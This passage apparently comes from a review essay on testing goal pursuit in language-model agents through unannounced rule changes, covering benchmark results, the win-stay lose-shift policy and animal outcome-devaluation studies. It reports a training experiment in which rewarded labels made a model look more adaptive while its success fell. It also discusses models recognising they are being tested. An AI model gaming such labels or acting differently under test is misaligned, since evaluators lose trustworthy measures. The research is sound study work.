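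| Model | Original | Hidden | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |
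| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 37% |

Every model did worse when the environment had changed, but performance on the original tasks only partly predicted the size of the drop. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks but trailed it by 12 on the tasks with hidden changes. Average success also fell on two other sets of tasks, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent on one and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on the other.

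More reasoning often helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success on hidden tasks rose from 41.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 61.9 per cent at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

The adaptation gap can mislead when models differ a lot in basic skill. On the hardest set, the gaps are fairly close, at 9.1 points for GPT-5.5 and 14.3 for Mistral-Large-3, but GPT-5.5 lost a tenth of its successes while Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds.

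Disclosing the change helped all seven models on the main set. On average, it recovered 71.7 per cent of the drop in success rate seen when the change was hidden, with a range across models from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent. Grok-4.20's success rate fell by 36.4 points to 35.5 per cent under the hidden change. The range implies that disclosure raised it by 21.5 to 29.9 points, to between 57 and 65 per cent, which is still 7 to 15 points below its rate on the original tasks.

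### What the disclosure gain contains

Disclosure may help agents with more than noticing the change. To see where agents went wrong when the change was hidden, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of every run. An agent "recognised" the change if it treated some result as unexpected, "diagnosed" it if it identified the cause well enough to guide a fix, and "revised" its strategy if it got past the obstacle with a new method.

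| Share of hidden runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often. GPT-5.5 then nearly always found the cause and a way round it, while Grok-4.20 often found neither.

The note raised Grok-4.20's success rate by at least 21.5 percentage points, and much of that gain must have come from runs in which the model would have detected a problem anyway. Grok-4.20 missed the change in 20 per cent of hidden runs, so turning those runs into successes could have added at most 20 points. A more realistic ceiling is about 14 points, because Grok-4.20 completes only 72 per cent of tasks when nothing has changed.

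For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives a gain of 13 to 18 points. The model missed the change in 19 per cent of runs, so almost all of its gain could have come from noticing the change. Two models can have similar recovery fractions for quite different reasons.

The note identifies the changed component and describes how it behaves, which is most of a diagnosis. The agent also gets the note before using any of its 32 turns on a plan that won't work. Testing an alert alone, such as "Something in this environment does not behave as usual", would separate noticing the change from diagnosing it. If Grok-4.20 gained little from the alert and a lot from the full note, diagnosis would be its main difficulty.

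The step labels show the same pattern. Grok-4.20's behaviour looks a lot like perseveration. It repeated a failed approach at least once in 41 per cent of hidden runs, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. After one such repetition, its next step was another repetition 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Grok-4.20 completed the task in 64 per cent of runs when it diagnosed the problem before revising its strategy, but in only 20 per cent when it revised without a diagnosis. A win-stay, lose-shift agent revises without diagnosing, so it would probably do badly on these tasks. The runs weren't a controlled comparison, though, since the problems that agents diagnosed may also have been easier to fix.

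### One model as solver, builder and judge

GPT-5.5 built the tasks, took the test and labelled the runs. The selection favours it because a changed task was kept only if GPT-5.5 solved it at least once in eight attempts, and no other model's results were used this way. The selection also works against it, because the changes target assumptions from its own runs. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so small differences between GPT-5.5 and its closest rivals don't mean much.

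The choice of tasks also affects the size of the gap. The pipeline searched for changes likely to cause mistakes by a weaker or less careful agent, and Singh and colleagues then sampled the final tasks to include small, medium and large drops in performance. The average gap of 30.7 points therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary software changes make an agent fail. Task selection affects the comparison between hidden and disclosed versions less, because both use the same changed environments and the same grader.

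The stage labels are more open to doubt than the success rates. The judge saw a description of the change and the grader's verdict on each run. It was instructed not to infer a stage from either, but it may still have been more likely to credit successful runs with a diagnosis. That would exaggerate the link between diagnosis and success.

The judge could also credit an agent only for what it showed in its reasoning and commands. GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 in a non-reasoning mode, so Grok-4.20 may have diagnosed some problems without writing the diagnosis down. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and adapted well, so the setting can't explain everything. Human raters who don't know how each run ended could check a sample of the labels with fairly little work.

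### Training on unchanged and changed tasks

Singh and colleagues also trained smaller models to see whether training would close the gap. They began with Qwen3-8B, an open model, and mostly used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. The training sets were all the same size. The last column below shows the gap divided by success on the original tasks.

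| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original | Hidden | Gap (points) | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO on unchanged tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO on unchanged tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed, all jobs different | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, each job in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |

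Ordinary training widened the gap between success on original and hidden tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the model probably did not become more rigid. It lost 80 per cent of its successes to the hidden change both before and after training. The gap grew because success on both kinds of task rose by the same factor, about 1.6.

Training on changed tasks reduced the share lost to about half. ECHO reached nearly the same success on hidden tasks without training on any changed tasks. Unlike plain GRPO, it also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, so learning how an environment responds may help an agent when the environment changes.

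An agent trained on thousands of altered environments has good reason to expect another. In the Bayesian account of noticing, it starts with a higher hazard rate and needs less evidence before it abandons a method. That expectation alone could explain its better results on hidden tasks, even if it pursues the objective no more firmly than before. The training experiments compare only the original and hidden versions. Adding the disclosed version would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that had mainly learned to suspect and diagnose changes should improve less on tasks where a note already describes the change.

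Some of the training made the model appear more adaptive without making it so. In a further experiment, the model had to label each command with its purpose, such as "diagnose" or "revise". Training with these labels raised success on hidden tasks to 37.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues then added a reward for trying a new fix after a failure and a diagnosis. The model followed 88 per cent of its failures with a command labelled as diagnosis or revision, up from 32 per cent. But its success on hidden tasks fell to 25.1 per cent, and the share of commands that failed rose from 17 to 41 per cent. A tester who counted those labels as signs of goal pursuit would therefore have ranked the less successful agent higher.

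### What the comparison says about goals

Singh and colleagues state that the disclosed version measures only how much of the lost success an agent can regain when it knows about the change, not adaptation. In a test of goals, the disclosed version mainly helps to interpret failures. An agent that fails the hidden version but passes the disclosed one was able to do the changed task, so its failure on the hidden version is poor evidence that it had no goal. An agent that fails both may lack the skill. A sceptic could reply that an agent that passes the disclosed version just read the prompt well, though it at least had to find the fix itself.

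Success on the hidden version is better evidence, but its strength depends on whether the change produces an error. When nohup fails to start a server, an error message appears, and a general habit of troubleshooting errors would be enough to respond to it. Other changes produce no error. In one task, the agent has to create a file for each of three software releases listed in a table. The changed table repeats its header row halfway down, so a simple script creates four files instead of three without an error.

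When the change is unannounced, the only warning is that the instruction asks for exactly three files. GPT-OSS-120B caught the mistake in one run, read the table and rebuilt the files. In another, it saw that there were four files, tried to delete one that didn't exist and declared the job finished. An agent would have a reason to look again only if it compared its results with the objective instead of just reacting to errors. This comparison is close to what goal pursuit means, so tasks with unannounced changes should be scored separately.

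### Disclosed rules in puzzle games

*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison in games. Its agents draw a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and they have to work out from rejected attempts the hidden rules that determine which paths count. In one experiment, two models played the first five levels of eight games, five times each, with three prompts. One prompt had no extra text. Another explained the controls and gave general advice about experimenting. The third explained the controls and stated the true rules, at about the same length as the advice.

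| Extra text | Opus 5: score | Opus 5: runs with all levels solved | Qwen3.8-27B: score | Qwen3.8-27B: runs with all levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 30 of 40 | 8.0 | 5 of 40 |
| Controls and advice | 63.6 | 34 of 40 | 9.1 | 6 of 40 |
| Controls and true rules | 97.8 | 40 of 40 | 10.1 | 6 of 40 |

The prompt with general advice is a control condition that the command-line study lacks. It shows that a longer prompt and an explanation of the controls did little for Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, so nearly all the improvement came from the rules.

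The size of that improvement depends on the measure. Compared with general advice, stating the rules raised Opus 5's score by 34 points, but it raised the share of runs in which the model solved every level by only 15 percentage points, from 34 of 40 runs to all 40. The score also depends on the number of actions, and an agent that takes twice as many as people did gets only a quarter of the credit for a level. An agent that has to discover the rules must use actions to experiment, so the score penalizes some necessary exploration.

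Qwen3.8-27B hardly benefited from disclosure, and its differences are well within the variation between repeated runs. It scored low even when given the rules, which suggests that it couldn't use them, although both models played with extended reasoning switched off. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated race between AI developers. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time but did much worse at tracking the changing state of the race. Showing it a verified calculation raised its accuracy from 52.1 to 75.6 per cent. An agent may therefore gain little from disclosure because it can't act on the rule, rather than because it had already discovered it.

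The rules in these puzzles are unknown from the start and never change, so the agent has no old rule to give up. The experiment measures how much having to discover the rules hurts the agent's performance, and it has no equivalent of the adaptation gap.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes a rule partway through but has no version that discloses the change. Its tasks are decisions in settings such as finance and healthcare. For each case, the agent sees eight pieces of information and picks one of four responses, from mild to strong. Only three of the eight matter, and the agent can test invented cases to find out which. The cases come in 12 batches. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, one of the three stops mattering, a different one starts to matter in its place, and another of the original three reverses its effect. The agent is not told about any of this.

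On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, the six models that had learned anything useful lost an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

The effect of the change is less consistent when whole runs with and without it are compared. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 52.9 with the change and 67.6 without it, while GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9 and 62.5. However, GPT-6 Sol tested an average of 99 different cases when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't, so part of the change's effect may have been extra exploration rather than a lower score.

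With only these two conditions, a tester can't tell whether an agent failed to notice the change or noticed it and ran out of time to learn the new rule. Wang, Lai and colleagues therefore also asked the agents which information mattered, once just before the change and once at the end. The two answers were identical in 36 per cent of episodes. Some of those agents had missed the change, but others may never have understood the original rule and repeated a wrong answer. Telling some agents exactly what had changed, at the moment it changed, would show how much of the lost accuracy they could recover in the remaining batches.

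## What discovery through feedback shows

Suppose an agent doesn't know that the keys have been swapped. It tries the yellow key, sees the door stay shut, and then opens the door with the blue one. Its prompt didn't state the new rule, so it must have used the results of its own actions. A sceptic can object to tests with announced changes that the agent may just be a good reader. That objection doesn't apply here, which is the main reason to let agents discover changes by playing.

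A different objection does apply. An agent that finds a changed rule through feedback may have just tried moves until one worked. The frogs James describes, which Goltz trapped under a glass bell, also found a way out, perhaps just by moving about until nothing stopped them.

### A policy that needs no plan

The main alternative to goal pursuit as an explanation for this behavior is win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating an action that worked and switching after one that failed. An agent following this strategy has to tell a win from a loss and remember its last action, but it doesn't need a map, an idea of how the lock works or an expectation about what the blue key will do. If there are only two keys and the yellow one fails, the agent switches to blue and opens the door on its second try in every game.

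An agent with a goal might open the door within two tries in only 95 per cent of games, because it sometimes tries the yellow key again. If the simple policy always opens it within two tries, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.95 to 1, so success does not favour a goal over the simple policy.

In some tasks, no amount of data could distinguish an agent that plans from one that follows a simple rule. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which 32 people and three macaques chose between two options. One was always rewarded and the other never was, and the two options swapped roles from time to time. The best possible policy is win-stay, lose-shift, which people followed in 98 per cent of reversals and the macaques in 89 per cent. People can plan, but a planner would follow the same policy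 in this task.

Language models don't always follow even win-stay, lose-shift, the policy of repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3 per cent of losses when they chose between two equally good options with little randomness in their output. This wasn't a mistake, because switching would have gained them nothing. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that no model followed any of several simple strategies throughout, including win-stay, lose-shift. A tester therefore has to measure how often an agent switches after a failure.

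Chance failures can distinguish the policy from an agent that weighs evidence, as with the lock that sometimes sticks. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a text game much like the key-and-door game. An obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit, and two tools lie beside it. Normally the usual tool works 80 per cent of the time and the other never works. In a changed world, only the other tool works. Every failure gives the same message, "nothing".

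Let π be the probability that the rule has changed. With one attempt left, the usual tool succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the other with probability π, so switching is better once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent. Each failure of the usual tool multiplies the odds of a change by five. If one obstacle in ten follows the changed rule, π is 36 per cent after one failure and 74 per cent after two, so an agent with one attempt left should switch only after the second. An agent using win-stay, lose-shift switches after the first. If two obstacles in ten follow the changed rule, π is 56 per cent after one failure, so both agents switch then. A tester can vary this proportion, tell the agents what it is, and see whether they switch after a different number of failures.

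### Making the simple policy fail

Adding more keys also helps. The table gives the average number of further attempts an agent needs after the yellow key fails, if exactly one of the other keys works.

| Keys in the game | Win-stay, lose-shift, with a random choice after each failure | Random choice among untried keys |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 11 | 10 | 5.5 |

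The first agent remembers only the last key that failed, so it may try the yellow key again. The second works through a list of keys, which is better but isn't planning either.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests whether agents can infer hidden rules from demonstrations, limits attempts to the number needed to try every possibility. An agent that infers the rule should finish well within the limit, while one that tries everything should only just manage. The number of attempts left over is therefore better evidence that an agent inferred the rule than success alone.

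Delayed feedback causes a different problem for the simple win-stay, lose-shift policy. Suppose the lock takes ten steps to respond. The agent tries the blue key, sees nothing happen and switches to the red one. The door then opens in response to the blue key, but the agent will start with the red key next time because it was holding that key when the door opened. An agent that allows for a delay can try one key and wait.

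The hardest case for win-stay, lose-shift is an action that seems to work but causes trouble later. Suppose the red and blue keys both open the door, but the red one also locks a gate further along the route. An agent that counts an open door as a win will keep using the red key and get stuck at the gate in game after game. To avoid this, it has to connect the locked gate with its earlier choice of key and judge the key by whether it leads to the green square. A version of the policy that judges whole games could also eventually give up the red key, but each game involves many choices, and the policy provides no way to tell which one to change.

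### Tools that silently stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests discovery through feedback with software tools instead of keys. The agent works as an office assistant. Each turn, it gets a request such as finding a 75-minute slot for two people on a Tuesday morning and drafting an email to propose it. It has 15 tools for looking up free slots, in three groups of five. All 15 take the same inputs and do the same job, but only one group works at any time. The other ten tools return a failure with no explanation, and the tools' names and descriptions give no hint of which ones work.

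Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye saved each session after turn 40 and continued it in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. After turn 65, each session split again in the same way, giving nine versions of a 90-turn session. The versions in which nothing changed served as controls, because the agent had the same history up to the split. Ye ran the whole set 16 times with each of four models, and the agent could see its full history throughout.

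Ye's three main measures are:

- **Target share:** the fraction of slot-lookup calls that go to the working group during one stretch of the session.
- **Set-shifting accuracy:** the target shares of all the stretches after the first switch, multiplied together.
- **Task completion:** the share of turns in which the agent calls at least one working lookup tool, uses the other kinds of tool the request needs, and does nothing forbidden, such as sending the email.

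An agent that calls one tool from each group in every turn has a target share of one third. Over three stretches, its accuracy is 1/27, or about 0.04, even though it may complete every task.

The first two result columns below are averages over the nine versions, with completion measured in the last stretch of each. The last two columns show completion after turn 40 when B kept working and when C took over.

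| Model | Accuracy | Completion | B keeps working | C takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 73% | 94% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 59% | 80% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 92% | 98% | 87% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 88% | 100% | 60% |

The two models with the highest accuracy completed the fewest tasks. GPT-5.5 had low accuracy because it usually called several groups in a turn, even when nothing had changed. Its target share was 52 per cent both when B kept working and when A returned, so its low score is poor evidence of rigidity.

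The controls give a better measure of how much a switch lowers completion. After the switch to C, completion was 11 points lower than in the control for GPT-5.5, 28 points lower for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about 40 points lower for the other two models.

GPT-5.5 was the best of the four models at completing the task but nearly the worst at following the hidden rule. The test did not penalize extra calls, so spreading them was a reasonable precaution, though Ye points out that in real use extra calls can slow an agent down and run into usage limits.

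High completion doesn't prove adaptation either, because an agent that always calls every group would complete every task without learning anything. Ye's categories also record which groups an agent called in a turn but not the order, so an agent that tried the old group first in every turn, failed and then tried another would look the same as one that deliberately hedged. Penalizing each call would count against both habits.

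A smaller test of Claude Opus 4.8, with six runs, provides better evidence that an agent was using feedback. When C took over, the model spread its calls and completed 99 per cent of tasks. When A started working again, the model sent 97 per cent of its calls to A. An agent that called everything regardless of feedback would not have narrowed its search like this.

Even task completion depends partly on how the agent reaches its answer. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, two lookup tools failed, so the agent took a time from a time-zone tool and drafted an email proposing 1:30 pm in Room 2A. In another run with the same request, the agent found a working lookup tool and proposed the same time and room. Only the second run counted as complete. By James's criterion, the first agent might deserve some credit for finding another way to the same end. But it may have been careless, since it kept calling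 tools from group A for the next 25 turns and never tried another group.

Ye also checked whether the bare failure message caused the low scores. On one path through the session, failed tools instead reported that they were temporarily unavailable. The share of turns in which GPT-5.5 called all three groups fell from 32 per cent to 17, but neither its accuracy nor DeepSeek-V4-Pro's improved. A lack of information about the failures doesn't explain the low scores.

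### Giving the agent the policy

In a further experiment, Ye added a paragraph to the system prompt describing a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. The agent was to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and switch groups as soon as a tool failed. It was also to avoid hedging by mixing groups in one turn.

With the prompt, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Once group C became the working group, neither model missed it in any turn. The two weaker models improved only slightly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 0.25 to 0.32 and MiMo-V2.5 from 0.13 to 0.15. When only group C worked, MiMo-V2.5 missed it in 44 per cent of turns, up from 34 per cent without the prompt. The prompted results come from eight runs per model.

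The improvement shows that the two stronger models could switch cleanly when asked to, but not that they had started to pursue the goal more firmly. The rule change is still unannounced, but the agent no longer has to work out how to respond to it, because the prompt describes exactly the behaviour that accuracy is scored on. A high score now mostly measures how well the model follows instructions.

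The ban on mixing groups may account for much of GPT-5.5's gain, because mixing was the main reason for its low score. Testing each instruction separately would show whether it does. If a weaker model can't carry out a policy even when it is spelled out, the model's earlier failure is poor evidence that it had no goal.

The descriptions of the tools also had a large effect. In a test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers that could each do the whole job. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn under the first description, with an accuracy of 0.00, and an average of 1.15 groups under the second, with an accuracy of 0.28. Neither description revealed which group was working. Calling every group was a sensible response to the first description, but a tester who saw only the accuracy score would have mistaken it for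 a failure to adapt.

A model that recognises a test might also behave more flexibly than usual. Ye searched the models' written reasoning for explicit references to a benchmark, test or experiment, and found them in none of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 35,095 reasoning items and in 37 of MiMo-V2.5's 44,240. Remarks that the tool results were simulated were also rare, at 0.01 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.31 per cent for MiMo-V2.5.

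This evidence is reassuring but fairly weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning was often just single words or fragments such as "All failed", which left little room for remarks about being tested, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Ye gives no figures for GPT-5.5, the model whose behaviour changed most with the prompt.

### Games with rules hidden from the start

Many games for language models, like the puzzles of Ning and colleagues, have hidden rules that never change, so the player has no old rule to give up. Players may also know that there is something to find. *DiG-bench* (2026), for example, tells both people and agents that they have to discover the rules. An agent has no such reason to experiment when a rule changes unannounced partway through a familiar game.

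*Learn2Play Bench* consists of 20 text games of this kind. In one, the agent gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. The agent knows its goal and the available actions. It plays five episodes of each game, or ten if the game is hard, and most versions of the agent can carry lessons from one episode to the next. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which in most games is the best possible.

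Half the games make win-stay, lose-shift less useful by changing the visible situation between episodes while keeping the rule. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and learns his tastes from what he accepts and rejects. His tastes stay the same while the menu changes, so choosing the menu position that worked last time doesn't help. In one run, GPT-5 Mini chose the first dish at every banquet in three of its five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes, concluded that sourness didn't matter, then ruled out temperature and tested saltiness.

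The researchers also measured how fast agents improved when the same situation repeated and when it changed. Claude Opus 5 gained 4.1 points per episode on repeated situations and 3.5 on changed ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 and 2.2. Sonnet 5's faster improvement on repeated situations would have been a misleading sign of how well it had learned the rules.

A model can find a rule and still plan badly. In Haunted Inn, the player gives each guest a room while avoiding combinations that break hidden taboos. In one episode, Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos correctly but filled rooms without planning ahead, leaving no safe room for a later guest. In the next episode, it kept rooms free for guests with few options. Its score rose only from 100 to 115, against a reference score of 200, and the guest list had changed, so the new way it assigned rooms is better evidence of replanning than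 the score.

Agents can also overgeneralize from a single failure. In GemForge, where players combine ingredients into gems, an Opus 5 agent tried one combination of advanced gems and failed. The system that rewrote the agent's prompt between episodes then added a rule against ever combining gems of that level or the next. The agent's score stayed at 83 for the last three episodes.

For comparison, 21 to 30 college students played each game without AI tools or code. The top student scores from each game averaged 84.3, slightly above the 81.8 scored by the best agent, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. But the researchers picked the best student separately for each game after seeing the scores. The average over all students was 43.6, so the best agents did much better than a typical participant.

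The top three students seemed to recover from setbacks more often than agents using Opus 5. After an episode in which their score fell, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the agents. The students' figure is based on only 39 setbacks, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A group's result can also fail to show what its members have discovered. In *OpenSocialJax*, agents in the cleaning game learned nearly all their tool recipes in the first two of five trials. In the harvesting game, every team eventually used up the shared apples, although Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol clearly outscored a simple program that ate apples as fast as it could. Running out of apples isn't good evidence that the agents had no goals, because each agent earned rewards for the apples it ate itself.

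ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the organisation ARC Prize, gives agents no instructions, so they have to work out both the rules and the objective. In late November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98, though some smaller recent models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, were below 6.

These results make trial and error an unlikely explanation for the best scores. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes on how objects interacted and used the notes to plan sequences of actions. Its best score was 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when the harness also preserved its reasoning between requests.

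GPT-5.5, which did so well on task completion in Ye's test, scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. We may therefore learn little about current models from Ye's results. But a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show how a model responds to an unannounced rule change either, because the games' mechanics are deterministic and the rules an agent learns don't change without notice.

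### Conditions that shift during play

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a Grid Game whose conditions change during play. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees only the 5-by-5 area around it, some of its observations are wrong, and its moves sometimes fail. Every 25 steps, actions can become less reliable or use more energy. Every 50 steps, the game may move the agent to another square, and after 100 steps the agent's abilities can change. Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes.

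| Model | Success on 6×6 | Success on 8×8 | Success on 10×10 | Average steps in successful 6×6 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 110 |

The success rates are weak evidence about adaptation. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini's successful games lasted 23 steps on average, so many of them must have ended before the first shift. Most of the other successes probably came after a single shift and before the first teleport. The main experiment also has no version with stable conditions, so it can't show how much the shifts lowered the scores.

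A shift in the Grid Game makes moving or sensing more costly, but it doesn't necessarily block a route that used to work. Some disruptions may even help. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka removed all the other difficulties and teleported GPT-5.2 every ten steps, it won nearly every game, perhaps because the teleports took it to new parts of the map. They ran only five games per setting.

The shifts are partly announced. The system prompt includes a warning that the world may change over time, and the log of recent events can include the entry "ENV SHIFT". An agent that reads this entry has been alerted to a shift but still has to find out what changed.

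In *AdaExploreBench*, which uses decision tasks instead of games, agents also get partial notice of rule changes. Wang and colleagues don't tell the agent whether or when the rule will change, but they warn in the opening prompt that it may. They also explain that a change can come only right after a batch of cases, and suggest considering more tests if a batch goes markedly worse than earlier ones.

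A win-stay, lose-shift strategy would still do little better than chance on this benchmark, because each case needs its own answer and repeating the last successful response doesn't help. To score well above chance, an agent has to work out which information matters and how. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67 on a scale where random choice scores 0. However, each decision takes a single step, so the benchmark tests inference more than replanning.

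Agents earn nothing directly from testing invented cases, so an agent that chooses its tests well is acting for a later result. Making agents run more tests raised the average number of different cases from 34 to 54 but didn't improve their scores. Letting them keep a record of the cases they had already decided raised scores by about 10 points. The agents could often use good evidence but were worse at choosing tests that would produce it.

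Agents also found it harder to reverse a belief than to replace one. In 18 per cent of episodes, they identified which piece of information had replaced another but missed the one whose effect had reversed. In 4 per cent, they identified the reversal but missed the replacement. The scoring explains some of this difference, since an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change.

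In one factory-scheduling task, rising output at first called for a weaker intervention and, after a rule change, for a stronger one. After the change, GPT-6 Sol tested two invented cases that differed only in the trend in output, and the results supported the new rule. But it then chose the strongest intervention for a case in which output was falling sharply, and at the end of the task it still reported that rising output called for a weaker intervention.

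## Changes the agent can see before it acts

Suppose an agent has opened the door with the yellow key 20 times. Before its next game, it watches another player try the yellow key, fail, and open the door with the blue one. Nobody tells the agent that the lock has changed, and it hasn't yet tried either key under the new rule. If it goes straight to the blue key, it can't have been following an announcement or learning from its own mistakes.

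Animal psychologists have used a similar idea since 1981 to test whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit.

### Spoiling the rat's food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then taught one group to dislike the earned food and a control group to dislike the free food. They did this by letting the rats eat the food and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got food for it, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the controls.

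Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats had never received a food they disliked after pressing the lever, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad. Psychologists call the procedure outcome devaluation.

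If the lever had still delivered food, a rat could have pressed it, disliked the food and learned to press less by ordinary trial and error. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to their sugar pellets pressed as much as rats without one when no food was delivered. Once pressing delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. A tester who had run only the second test would have wrongly concluded that these rats had been pressing for the pellets all along.

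Getting nothing is also feedback, since a rat can learn from it that the lever has stopped working. Experimenters deal with this by comparing groups that both get nothing, and often by keeping the test short. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* used a test similar to a choice between two keys. Each of two levers had earned the rats a different food. They ate their fill of one food, then had five minutes with both levers, neither of which delivered food. They pressed the lever for the food they had just eaten less than the other one.

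The result can depend on which action the experimenter counts. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride straight after a session with sugar water, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to create an aversion. In a test without rewards the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others but the first action just as often.

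In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after the illness did perform the first action less. Balleine and colleagues concluded that a rat has to experience its new dislike before that dislike affects actions far from the reward. Testers of game agents should therefore record which key an agent fetches as well as which one it puts in the lock.

### Longer training and its disputed effect

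Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing the lever after the food was devalued. The usual explanation is that repetition turns the action into a habit, so the sight of the lever triggers it regardless of what the food is now worth. On this account, an agent that has used the yellow key 500 times should be less likely to change its behavior when the rules change than one that has used it five times.

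The evidence is mixed, though. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found no effect of repetition in people, and notes that other researchers haven't always replicated the effect in animals. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that were insensitive to devaluation at the start of training, before they had much chance to form a habit.

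Tricomi and colleagues did find the effect in people. Participants pressed keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, they pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing as before. Three later studies failed to replicate this, including two of the experiments in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, which reports five failures to induce habits.

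Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many people who seemed to act out of habit had still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced snacks with money and made the devalued outcome a loss. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three, and the amount of training again made no difference. Far fewer students than in the earlier studies kept working for the devalued outcome, and those who did had more often misunderstood the instructions.

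Persisting with the old behavior is evidence of a habit only if the participant knows what has changed. For a language-model agent, the tester can check this by asking copies of the agent which key now opens the door. Those copies should not also play the game, because the question might prompt them to think about the lock.

### The worth of an outcome and the way to it

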